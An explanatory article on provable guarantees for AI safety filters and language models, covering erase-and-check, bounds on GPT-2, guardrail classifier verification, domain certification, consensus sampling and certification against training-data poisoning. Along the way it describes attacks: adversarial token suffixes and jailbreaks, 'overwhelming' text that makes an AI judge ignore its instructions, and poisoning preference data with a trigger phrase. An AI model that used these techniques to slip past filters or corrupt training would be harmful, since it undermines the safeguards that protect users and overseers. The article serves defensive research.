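A certified verdict can still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the verdict is stable. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses Cohen and colleagues' procedure as an attack, to find inputs for which a smoothed classifier provably gives the same wrong verdict on everything nearby.

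### Counting added tokens

These methods need adapting for text, because words have no intermediate values between them. One solution is to measure the size of a change by the number of tokens an attacker may add. Kumar and colleagues introduced erase-and-check in 2023 to protect safety filters against attackers who disguise a harmful prompt by adding tokens to it. The added text is often gibberish that a computer search has found to work.

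In the simplest version, the attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. One of them must be the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags the original, the procedure will block the altered prompt whatever the attacker added. This proof is easy to follow and requires no knowledge of how the filter works.

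The cost depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. For up to 20 tokens at the end, the procedure needs 21 calls to the filter. If the attacker may insert up to three tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt has 100, the procedure has to try every way of removing up to three:

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 calls

If each call took a hundredth of a second, checking one prompt would take 28 minutes.

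The guarantee also depends on how well the filter catches unaltered harmful prompts. If a filter catches 90% of a set of these prompts, erase-and-check will catch at least 90% of them after an attacker has added tokens. But the 90% comes from ordinary testing and may not hold for other prompts. On Young's new harmful prompts, for example, wrapping Qwen3Guard in erase-and-check would certify only the one-third of prompts that Qwen3Guard already caught.

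The procedure can also block more harmless prompts than the filter alone, because every extra version is another chance of a false alarm. If each of the 21 versions had an independent 1% chance of triggering the filter, the procedure would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions are so similar, but it can't be lower than the filter's own false alarm rate.

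### Bounds on language models themselves

More recent work tries to carry bounds through a language model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhang and colleagues let every number in every embedding change by up to 0.002. They certified that the model's top choice for the next token would still beat the 20 highest-scoring tokens in 45 of 50 cases, and the entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in 20 of 50. Each case took about 18 seconds.

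Zhang and colleagues have not fully proved the end-to-end results, because they allowed for errors that build up across layers by doubling an estimate based on samples. An attack search over 450 combinations of input and permitted change found no counterexample, but a search like this cannot prove that none exists. The certified region is also tiny. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, and an attacker can only type real tokens, so the original prompt is usually the only one in the region that anyone could submit.

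How loose the bounds become depends partly on the network's design. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested text classifiers that read one token after another and keep a running memory. In two older designs, the GRU and the LSTM, the size of the change that interval bounds could certify shrank to almost nothing over long stretches of text. It did not do so in Mamba and one other design, both of which update each memory cell by multiplying it by a number that is never negative. Multiplying this way means the lowest input always gives the lowest output, so interval bounds lose very little. The main run covered only 50 documents, but the result suggests that developers who want certificates could choose an architecture that suits the method.

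### Text that a model provably ignores

A proof can cover a far larger set of texts if the model places almost no attention on the part that varies. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, call a model "overwhelmed" by a fixed text if its next token stays the same whatever is added, up to a given length, between that text and a fixed final token. With 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, this covers more than 10^89 different additions.

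W is a limit on how much the added text could change the score of any possible next token. The proof compares W with the gap between the highest and second-highest scores in one example. If W is less than half the gap, the added text can't change which token scores highest. Suppose the top two tokens score 10 and 6, and W is 1.5. The top token's score can fall no lower than 8.5 and the other's can rise no higher than 7.5, so the top token still scores highest.

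To find W, the algorithm uses the fact that each attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it reads. The algorithm calculates the highest attention score each added token could get and the lowest each fixed token could get. Together these limit the share of attention the added text can attract. The algorithm then bounds how much the remaining operations could magnify the added text's effect. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the length of the fixed text and the cube of the length of the added text.

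The experiments were much narrower than the theorem. Stambler and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on news articles and tested only additions that rearranged the tokens of a fixed quotation from *Hamlet* or Hemingway. For these additions, they proved that some fixed texts overwhelm the model, including "what is it" repeated many times. Below about 180 tokens, lengthening the fixed text made little difference to the bounds. The method extends in principle to models with more layers, but the bounds become too loose to be useful.

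A proof may succeed because the judge is faulty. An AI judge should ignore a plea for a high mark at the end of an answer, but if it ignores everything after its instructions, it isn't judging the answer. Stambler and colleagues point out that attackers could use an overwhelming text to make a model disregard part of its instructions.

### The same request in different words

The main objection to all these certificates is that they measure the wrong kind of distance. An attacker can change any number of tokens as long as the request keeps its meaning. A complete rewrite or a French translation may share almost no tokens with the original request and still mean the same thing. Conversely, "mix bleach with ammonia" and "never mix bleach with ammonia" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

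Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. Even a better verifier could not certify those predictions as stable, because they do change. The figure may not carry over to filters, since the best next word can reasonably depend on earlier wording, while a verdict on whether a request is harmful should depend on it less.

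Certificates can cover synonym swaps if researchers list the synonyms in advance. A sentence of 20 words with five options for each has about 10^14 versions, too many to check one by one. Ladner and Althoff enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a single region and combine these regions into a set that contains every version. But current verifiers could not propagate this set through the whole of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff checked individual layers, constructing a separate set for each. Replacing words with synonyms also leaves out paraphrases that change word order or sentence length.

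The sentence classifiers in the verification competition allow for more varied rewording. Their designers altered characters and words, had a language model rephrase whole sentences, and drew a box around the embeddings of all the versions of each sentence. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions about whether the classifier is right everywhere in a box, but in 662 of them it found a point that the classifier got wrong. Some of these points may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover only a small network with 128 hidden units, and leave out the language model that computes the embeddings. A paraphrase that was not among the versions used to draw the box may fall outside it, where the proof does not apply.

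A proof that covers every paraphrase needs a precise specification of which texts mean the same thing, and nobody has one. One alternative is to define the region the proof covers in the model's internal space, where harmful requests may lie close together even if their wording is very different.

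## A formal check of guardrail classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) define harm in terms of a classifier's internal representations. A guardrail classifier built on a language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and computes a harm score from it. Kezins and colleagues enclosed the representations of known harmful prompts in a region and checked whether every point in that region scores above the blocking threshold.

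Kezins and colleagues present their work as the first formal safety analysis of guardrail classifiers, which is true only in a narrow sense. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, had already certified a harmful-prompt filter with a procedure called erase-and-check. With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure was guaranteed to catch 92% of a set of harmful prompts, even if an attacker added any text of up to 20 tokens to the end. It still labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly. Ladner and colleagues also describe the small sentence classifiers in the verification competition as possible filters for larger systems. Kezins and colleagues add an attempt to cover a whole kind of harm in a language-model guardrail, instead of edits to one prompt at a time.

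### Checking only the final score

Kezins and colleagues leave most of the network out of the proof. They check only the last step, which avoids both the loose bounds of a deep transformer and the need to specify which texts mean the same thing. This step has the same simple form as Anthropic's linear probe:

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the representation, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. The weighted sum is called the pre-activation. The sigmoid function σ converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The score always rises as the pre-activation rises, so the lowest score in a region is at the point with the lowest pre-activation.

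That point is easy to find if the region is a box, in which each number xᵢ can take any value from a lower limit lᵢ to an upper limit uᵢ. A number with a positive weight does the most damage at its lower limit, and one with a negative weight at its upper limit. The lowest pre-activation is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, so is the score of every other point in the box. This bound is exact because there is only one layer and the limits on each number are independent.

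Suppose a representation has only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, and the bias b is 0.5. The box runs from (0.2, 0) to (1, 1). The lowest pre-activation is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = −0.1, which gives a score of 0.475, so the box fails at a threshold of 0.5. If the second number is instead at most 0.8, the same classifier has a lowest pre-activation of 0.1 and a score of 0.525, so the box passes.

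The failing point may also be far from any known prompt. The original box could have come from just two harmful prompts, at (0.2, 0) and (1, 1). They score 0.71 and 0.82, both above the threshold, but the box also includes the corner (0.2, 1), which fails with a score of 0.475. A tilted box running along the line between the two prompts would exclude that corner and pass.

Kezins and colleagues tilt their boxes for this reason, using a technique from *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023). They rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the harmful representations vary most, which leaves less empty space in the box. They rotate the weights to match, so every prompt keeps the same score.

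### Why the boxes failed

Kezins and colleagues trained one classifier each on BERT and GPT-2, which are small, old language models, and a third on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They drew the boxes around 10,000 harmful statements from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a collection of statements about 13 minority groups written by GPT-3. Nearly all the statements avoid slurs and swearing, which makes the hateful ones hard to detect. "Harm" in this study therefore means mostly subtle hate speech, and the results do not apply to other harms, such as requests for help with weapons.

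For each classifier, Kezins and colleagues tried one box around all 10,000 representations and then several smaller boxes around clusters of them. They tested each configuration at two thresholds. The "optimal" threshold best balanced catching 100 harmful test prompts with passing 100 harmless ones, and the "pessimistic" threshold was low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts. Every configuration failed at both thresholds, which they describe as mathematical proof of "safety holes".

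For the single boxes, running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts used to draw the boxes would have given the same answer as the proof. Some of those prompts scored below the pessimistic thresholds, and any box that contains one of them must fail. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, while the thresholds were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. Kezins and colleagues mention the low scores as evidence that the holes are real, and they are right that the classifiers miss some known harmful prompts.

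A formal proof adds very little when the last step is a weighted sum. On a straight line between two points, the pre-activation lies between its values at the two ends. The lowest score in the convex hull of a set of known prompts (the smallest region without dents that contains them) therefore belongs to one of those prompts, and testing them all settles the question for the whole hull. Checking a box around the prompts can give a different answer only if the box contains a failure outside the hull, where there are no known prompts.

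This reasoning does not fully explain why the smaller boxes failed, because the clustering method can leave unusual prompts outside every cluster. Kezins and colleagues report one verdict for each set of boxes, which shows only that at least one box in each set failed. The cause could be a known prompt that scores too low or an empty corner.

Some of the low scores may reflect wrong labels. Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled each statement according to the kind of examples they had given GPT-3. Human annotators checked some of the statements labelled toxic and agreed that 94.5% were hate speech. At that rate, about 550 of the 10,000 would not be hate speech. But the two low-scoring examples that Kezins and colleagues print contain lists of sexist and anti-Chinese stereotypes, so wrong labels can't explain every miss.

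The low scores also show how little 100 test prompts can establish. Llama caught all 100, but a classifier that misses about 3% of such prompts could do the same.

### What the boxes contain

If a box had passed, the certificate would have covered only prompts whose representations fall inside it. To estimate this coverage, Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around 9,900 harmful prompts and tested them on 100 other harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the unseen harmful prompts. Using several boxes raised this to at most 28%, but they also contained more harmless prompts.

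Kezins and colleagues attribute this to how the larger model spreads out its representations of harm. The number of dimensions probably matters too. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and a new prompt is outside the box if even one of them is out of range. In any one direction, a new prompt from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. If the 4,096 directions were independent, a new prompt would have about a 44% chance of staying within range in all of them. They are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a box with so many sides will leave out many prompts that closely resemble the ones used to draw it.

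GPT-2's single box had the opposite problem. It contained 83% of the unseen harmful prompts but also roughly half of the harmless ones. If the classifier had passed the check on that box, it would have been certified to block all those harmless prompts too, so a good classifier should fail the check there.

In earlier experiments with much smaller classifiers, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured the trade-off between making boxes easy to certify and making them contain new sentences. They used two sets of sentences, one of questions about whether the user was talking to a robot and one of medical queries. A single large box around each set contained 51% of unseen rewordings for the robot questions and 37% for the medical queries, but the verifier could certify neither box. With a tiny box around each sentence, the verifier certified 89% of the boxes for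 the robot questions and 98% for the medical queries, but these boxes contained less than 2% of the rewordings.

Casadio and colleagues made progress by drawing boxes around rewordings, as in the verification competition, and training the classifier on the worst points they could find inside such boxes. For the medical queries, a verifier then certified 82% of the boxes, which together contained 29% of the unseen rewordings. Kezins and colleagues did not train their classifiers this way, so those classifiers' failures do not show that a guardrail designed for certification would also fail.

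Rewordings can also introduce errors into the specification. In one case, a language model was given a message asking whether the user was talking to a human, and rephrased it as a general question about enjoying conversation. If a box contains both sentences, a certificate for it proves that the classifier gets the second one wrong.

### Coverage instead of a yes or no

A box fails if a single point in it scores too low, however unusual that point is. Kezins and colleagues therefore also used a Gaussian mixture, which describes the harmful representations as one or more overlapping clouds, each thinning out from its center like a bell curve. They defined coverage as the probability that a point drawn at random from the fitted clouds scores above the threshold.

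Because the pre-activation is a weighted sum, its values within each cloud also follow a bell curve, with some mean m and standard deviation s. For a threshold τ, the coverage of one cloud is

1 − Φ((ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − m) / s)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve to the left of x. The total is an average over the clouds, weighted by size. A threshold of 0.8, for example, corresponds to a pre-activation of 1.39. If a cloud has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is 0.81 standard deviations below the mean, and the coverage is 79%.

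The table compares coverage with the results on the 200 test prompts, calculated from the accuracy figures that Kezins and colleagues report:

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 (optimal) | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 (pessimistic) | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (optimal) | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 90% |
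| GPT-2 | 0.15 (pessimistic) | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 (both) | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 80% |

High coverage does not mean a classifier is good. BERT reaches 100% only at a threshold where it flags most harmless prompts, and a filter that blocked everything would also score 100%.

Coverage is also a poor estimate of how many harmful prompts a classifier catches. If Llama caught 80% of them, as its coverage suggests, the chance of its catching all 100 test prompts would be about one in five billion. BERT caught 86, compared with the roughly 55 expected from its coverage. Either the clouds fit the real representations badly or the test prompts were unusually easy. For Llama, the researchers had to use a simplified cloud that ignores how the 4,096 numbers vary together, and they acknowledge that its spread may be inaccurate.

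For BERT, which has a single cloud, the calculation amounts to fitting one bell curve to the 10,000 pre-activations and reading off the share above the threshold. Counting the prompts that score above the threshold would be simpler and would give the share directly, without assuming the distribution has a particular shape. Coverage is a probabilistic certificate only for points drawn from the fitted clouds, and an attacker's prompts may not resemble those points.

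### From points back to prompts

Almost no point in a box represents a real prompt, because a box contains infinitely many points and only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length. Proving that a box contains a low-scoring point therefore does not prove that a real prompt could get past the classifier.

A failing point that came from a real prompt identifies that prompt in principle. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost certainly have different final representations in models of the same general type as GPT-2 and Llama. Kezins and colleagues' claim that it is "fundamentally impossible" to turn a failing point back into a prompt is therefore too strong for such points. However, nobody has an efficient way to recover a prompt from its final representation alone.

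Recovering a prompt from its representation is practical with more information. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used GPT-2's final-layer numbers for every token in a prompt, not just the last, and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. This does not help with an empty corner of a box, where there is no prompt to recover. Showing that such a corner is dangerous would require searching for real prompts whose representations lie near it, which is a form of red-teaming.

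### What the low cost leaves out

Once a box is drawn, the time to check it grows linearly with the number of dimensions. For Llama, a check takes about 8,000 FLOPs, while running the model on a single token takes roughly two million times as many. Training and checking the three classifiers took about four hours of GPU time in total.

The proof is also short enough for a person to follow, unlike the millions of cases that branch and bound can generate. But the specification is hard to read. A box for Llama consists of 4,096 pairs of limits along rotated axes, and nobody can tell from them which sentences the box contains. Classifiers trained from a constitution at least start from rules in plain English. This method uses 10,000 examples instead, so the certificate doesn't cover any kind of harm missing from them.

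The check takes little compute because it skips the transformer that turns text into a representation. The score depends only on that representation, so a jailbreak can succeed only if the transformer gives a harmful request a representation that scores below the threshold. The proof doesn't rule this out because it doesn't cover the transformer. Researchers would have to bound the transformer as well, and the bounds they have obtained for GPT-2 cover only changes too small to replace one word with another.

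## Bounding what a language model can say

Checking a model's finished answers before releasing them can give a guarantee for every prompt without bounding a transformer. An attacker controls the prompt, so the check has to use a standard that the prompt cannot affect. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) applies this idea to chatbots that should stick to one subject. Its example is a health adviser that refuses to help with tax fraud but offers a five-point plan once the user adds a string of odd symbols to the request.

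### A limit on each forbidden answer

Let L(y | x) be the probability that a language model gives the answer y to the prompt x. Emde and colleagues define an atomic certificate for y as a number ε such that L(y | x) ≤ ε for every possible x. A domain certificate is a single ε that bounds this probability for every answer in a forbidden set F. F need not include every off-topic answer. Emde and colleagues suggest leaving out harmless nonsense, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times, and including answers that somebody might want or that could do damage.

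Their method, VALID, adds a small language model called the guide, trained only on text from the permitted subject. The guide never sees the prompt. It assigns each answer a probability G(y), which is high if the answer reads like the text it was trained on. The system then works as follows:

1. The main model writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. If L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y), the system releases the answer.
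3. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries again. After T failed attempts it refuses the request.

The number k limits how much more likely an answer can be under the main model than under the guide. The answer can be up to twice as likely per token, on average, with k = 1, and up to four times as likely with k = 2.

The guarantee follows in a few lines. On any one attempt, the main model writes y with probability L(y | x). If this exceeds 2^(kN) G(y), the system never releases y in response to that prompt. If it doesn't, the chance of writing y on that attempt is at most 2^(kN) G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the whole system M satisfies

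M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. Smoothing and erase-and-check, by contrast, protect only inputs close to a given one.

A prompt such as "Repeat after me" may make the main model almost certain to produce a forbidden answer, but L(y | x) is then close to 1, so the system blocks the answer under this rule. To obtain the answer, an attacker needs a prompt that makes the main model unlikely to give it.

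Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with a main model that gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on the subject and 0.01 if it is not, so the models differ by a factor of 2 or 10 per token. Setting k = 2 allows a factor of up to 4, so the test accepts the on-subject answer and rejects the off-subject one. With one attempt, the bound for a forbidden answer of ten tokens is (4 × 0.01)^10, or about 10^-14. For a permitted answer of the same length, it is (4 × 0.05)^10, or about 10^-7. The main model gives the permitted answer a probability of 10^-10, which is already below the bound, so the bound does not restrict it.

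### Medical questions and a narrow guide

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The main models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the guides had 34 to 184 million. For the medical system, the forbidden answers came from SQuAD, a collection of general-knowledge questions, with the medical topics removed. The other two systems had to reject texts such as film reviews and passages from an old Bible.

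The researchers set k so that each system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted answers. In all three domains, 95% of the forbidden answers then had a bound below 10^-10. A domain certificate is harder to get because it depends on the worst answer in the sample. For the medical system, achieving a bound of 10^-5 on every forbidden answer required rejecting 15% of permitted ones. That bound would still allow an attacker sending ten requests a second to extract the worst answer about once every three hours.

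Tighter certificates make the system less useful. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, the main model alone scored 73.4%. Emde and colleagues then counted a question as correct only if the system would also release the full written answer. The score fell to 66.7% with a bound of 10^-5 and to 47.7% with a bound of 10^-10.

The results were much worse on medical and biological questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark. The system scored 37.1% with a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with a bound of 10^-10. Emde and colleagues attribute this to the guide, which was trained on PubMedQA, because many of the exam answers were unlike that data. The permitted domain was therefore closer to text resembling PubMedQA than to medicine as a whole.

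The extra computation is modest. Training the medical guide took about two hours on eight H100 graphics processors, and the guide is about 2% of the size of the main model. Repeated attempts add more computation, since each requires another answer from the main model. Allowing five attempts roughly halved wrongful refusals at most settings but made the bound five times looser. Users also have to wait for the whole answer, because the system cannot test it until it is complete.

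A guide that isn't given the question can also approve a bad answer. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax adviser whose guide accepts "Once a year" as a normal answer about tax returns. The system might give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. The guides are also too weak to reliably distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A certified medical chatbot could therefore stay on its subject and still give dangerous medical advice.

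### One answer or all of them

The bound applies to each forbidden answer separately, and there may be an enormous number of ways to write a plan for tax fraud. Emde and colleagues suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second, and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, needs a bound of about 10^-9. The system would handle about 315 million requests a year, so that figure is right for one particular answer, but it does not limit how often the system gives forbidden answers overall.

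The example with ten tokens shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each position has 25 possible tokens, every combination of them makes a forbidden answer, and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01. That makes 25^10, or about 10^14, forbidden answers, each with a bound of about 10^-14. These bounds add up to 1, so together they guarantee nothing. A prompt could, in principle, make the main model choose evenly among the 25 tokens, giving each a probability of 0.04, exactly four times the guide's figure. The system would then release a forbidden answer every time. Finding such a prompt for a real model might be very hard, but the certificate does not rule it out.

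Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list all the forbidden answers or add up their bounds, so they report the largest bound in a finite sample. Anyone with the guide can calculate the bound for an answer outside the sample, but it may be larger than the one reported.

Nazeri and colleagues bound the total probability of a harmful answer, but only for one prompt at a time. They get an upper bound from repeated sampling and a lower bound by searching for harmful answers and adding up their exact probabilities. The lower bound is certain, given the oracle's labels, and it can show that a model is unsafe even when harmful answers are too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling.

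*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a bound that holds for every prompt and every set of unsafe answers at once, but the bound is relative to the risk of the models used. The algorithm draws an answer from one of several models and tends to accept it only if enough of the others might also have given it. After R failed rounds it refuses. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the safest s models, where s is chosen in advance. With R = 10 and s = 3, if the three safest models would each give an unsafe answer once in a million times, the risk is at most one in 100,000. The method is a good defence against a flaw hidden in one model but a poor one against a jailbreak that works on all of them, because then even the safest models are unsafe. The algorithm may also refuse often if good models word their answers very differently.

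A third approach, designed to prevent copyright infringement, gives the guide the prompt. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) blends a large model's predictions for each token with those of the guide, a small model trained only on openly licensed text. A fixed budget limits how far the blend may drift from the small model over a whole answer, averaged over possible answers. For one pair of models, this took 1.1 times the usual computation. The small model's predictions can fit the conversation, which avoids mistakes like the shower answer, but a prompt can now also change the probabilities it assigns.

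### Voting by models trained on separate data

All these guarantees take the trained models as given. If an attacker added tax-fraud advice to the guide's medical training text, G(y) would rise for the answers the guide should block, and so would the bound. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses this kind of tampering in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers labelled to show which is better.

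One method divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models answer a prompt by voting on each token in turn. An altered example can affect only the model trained on its shard, but the proof assumes the worst case, in which a single altered example lets the attacker control that model's vote. Each controlled vote can reduce the leading token's lead by at most two, by switching from the leader to its closest rival, so a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes is safe against k altered examples.

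This argument does not depend on how the networks work, so it applies to models with billions of parameters, whereas the exact method of Sosnin and colleagues is practical only for small linear models. The certificate also applies if an attacker has already altered up to k examples, in which case it shows that the original data would have produced the same token.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two properties that a voting system might have. Stability means that tampering cannot change the output at all, and validity means that it cannot turn the output into a specified harmful one. Tampering that makes a reply about cleaning start with "To" instead of "You" breaks stability but does no harm, whereas tampering that makes the reply recommend mixing bleach with ammonia is dangerous.

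Validity is easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token, with 10 votes for "You", 6 for "To", 4 for "First" and none for "Mix", which begins the harmful reply. Two altered examples could tie "You" and "To", so the first token is certifiably stable against only one. To make "Mix" win, the attacker must alter six examples, moving five votes from "You" and one from "To", which puts "Mix" ahead by 6 to 5. The reply is therefore valid at this token against up to five altered examples.

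Later tokens need more care, because changing one token alters the context for every token after it. A stability certificate for a passage is therefore limited by the token that is easiest to change. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker give the models the start of the harmful reply and check, token by token, whether an attacker could make them continue it.

### The experiments with 20 shards

Ghitu and Wicker split a human-preference dataset published by Anthropic into 20 shards and trained three small language models on it. The table gives the average number of tokens each certificate covers, which they call its horizon. The harmful replies were answers labelled in the dataset as helpful but possibly unsafe.

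| Model | Stability, 1 altered example | Stability, 9 altered | Validity, 1 altered | Validity, 9 altered | Validity, 9 altered, certified jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 6.1 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 9.2 | 22.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5.8 | 0.3 | 20.5 | 8.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 6.3 | 0.5 | 25.4 | 8.6 | 21.2 |

With 20 shards, this stability certificate can cover at most nine altered examples, and only when the vote is unanimous. The vote on the first token was unanimous in 45.5% of cases for OLMo-1B and 9.6% for Gemma2-2B. Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised the stability horizon against one altered example to about eight tokens.

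The last column comes from certifying 100 prompts together. The ordinary certificate allows for an attacker who aims all nine alterations at the prompt being checked, but a real attacker has to choose one set of alterations for all the prompts. Suppose one reply can be changed only by corrupting five particular shards, and another only by corrupting five different ones. An attacker with five alterations can change either reply but not both, so neither can be certified individually, but at least one will stay the same. The joint certificate therefore guarantees that a certain share of replies will stay the same, without identifying which. That may be enough for someone managing a whole service, but it is of little use to a user who depends on one particular reply.

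The validity results also concern exact wording. An attacker who cannot make the models produce a particular harmful reply might still get them to give the same advice in other words. Stability avoids this problem because it rules out every change, but it covers only a few tokens.

High stability can also be a sign of poor training. Twenty models that had learned nothing from the preference data would vote unanimously and get perfect scores. Ghitu and Wicker found that later parts of replies were often more stable than earlier ones because the models defaulted to stock phrases and refusals. Each model had seen little data, which made this tendency worse.

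Training 20 models took no more computation than training one, because each shard's model took 250 training steps and the single model used for comparison took 5,000. Using them takes more computation, because all 20 have to run for every token. In another experiment, 500 models voted on which software tool an AI agent should call. Half of the calls were certified against roughly 250 altered examples, or 0.5% of the training data. But on a single graphics processor, the time for each call rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay but not the computation. Voting on phrases of five tokens instead of single tokens cuts the computation for validity checks by a factor of about five.

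Voting also helped against an attack far too large for the certificates to cover. Ghitu and Wicker altered about 10% of the preference data, enough to reach every shard, to make the models mention a chosen subject whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". In the worst case tested, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the 20 models voting together.

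*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that would avoid running many models. It is designed to counter attackers who swap the labels on some preference pairs, so that the worse answer counts as the better one. The method finds the K pairs that most influence training and either removes them or gives them less weight.

### A subject or a count

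The domain certificate from Emde and colleagues is a proof about the probabilities the guide assigns, not about the phrase "medical questions only", which anyone can roughly understand. The guide learned its subject from about 200,000 questions and answers that nobody is likely to read in full. A person can still test the certificate one answer at a time, by running the guide on a worrying answer and calculating the limit on how often the system could give it.

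The poisoning certificate is more precise. The claim "No change to nine or fewer training examples could alter this word" can be understood without defining harm or subject, and anyone with the list of votes can check it by hand. Ghitu and Wicker suggest showing such counts to users directly. For example, when an AI assistant proposes a bank transfer, its screen could show the amount and recipient in green if changing them would take many altered examples, and in red if the user should check them.

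The count is useful only to someone who knows how many examples an attacker could alter. Nine may be enough if the attacker has to bribe an annotator for each change, but not if one contractor supplies thousands of comparisons. Neither proof relies on the networks' internals, so neither certificate shows how the model arrives at its answers.

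## Short proofs built from human explanations of a network

Understanding how a network reaches its answers can greatly reduce the computation needed to prove how often those answers are right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks small enough to understand almost completely. They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network trained on fewer than 2.5% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and on average the networks got 99.92% of all inputs right.

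Anyone can prove such a figure by running the network on every input. A compact proof reaches a similar conclusion with much less computation. The researchers had to understand what the network was doing to find one.

### How the networks find the largest number

Each network has one attention head and almost nothing else. The head divides its attention among the four input numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. If the input is 12, 40, 38, 7, 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38 and about 92% of the total, so the network outputs 40.

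Two other parts of the network have little effect. One makes attention depend on the order of the numbers. The other, the "direct path", carries the last number to the output without passing through the attention head. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of order on attention to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

Ablation, a standard test of an explanation, replaces a part of the network with zero or an average value. It can show that the part hardly matters on typical inputs, but a proof also has to rule out rare inputs on which it matters a lot. Gross and colleagues therefore use "pessimal ablation", which sets every unexplained part to the value that would do the most harm.

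An explanation that supports a proof must meet a much harder standard than one that only describes how a network works. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross compared it to explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to describe the growth processes and also show that nothing anywhere in the body acts like a poison.

### Checking fewer cases

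The proofs have two parts. In the first, people prove mathematically that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of a network with this design, whatever its weights. In the second, a computer runs the calculation on a particular network's weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of computation in the second part and don't count the time people spend studying the network.

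The largest saving comes from the way attention combines the input numbers. For the input (50, 12, 30, 20), each number adds to or subtracts from 50's lead over a given wrong answer, in proportion to the attention it gets. If 50 contributes 9, and 12, 30 and 20 contribute −2, −3 and −1, the lead is 3, so 50 beats that answer.

Two simpler inputs, (50, 12, 12, 20) and (50, 30, 30, 20), have totals of 4 and 2, and the original input's total is halfway between them. If 50 wins on both simpler inputs, it must also win on the original. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. It allows for order by assuming the least favourable arrangement.

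The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values, regardless of how many numbers the network reads. This "cubic" proof takes about 2^25 FLOPs (34 million), while checking every input takes about 2^47 (140 trillion). The proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

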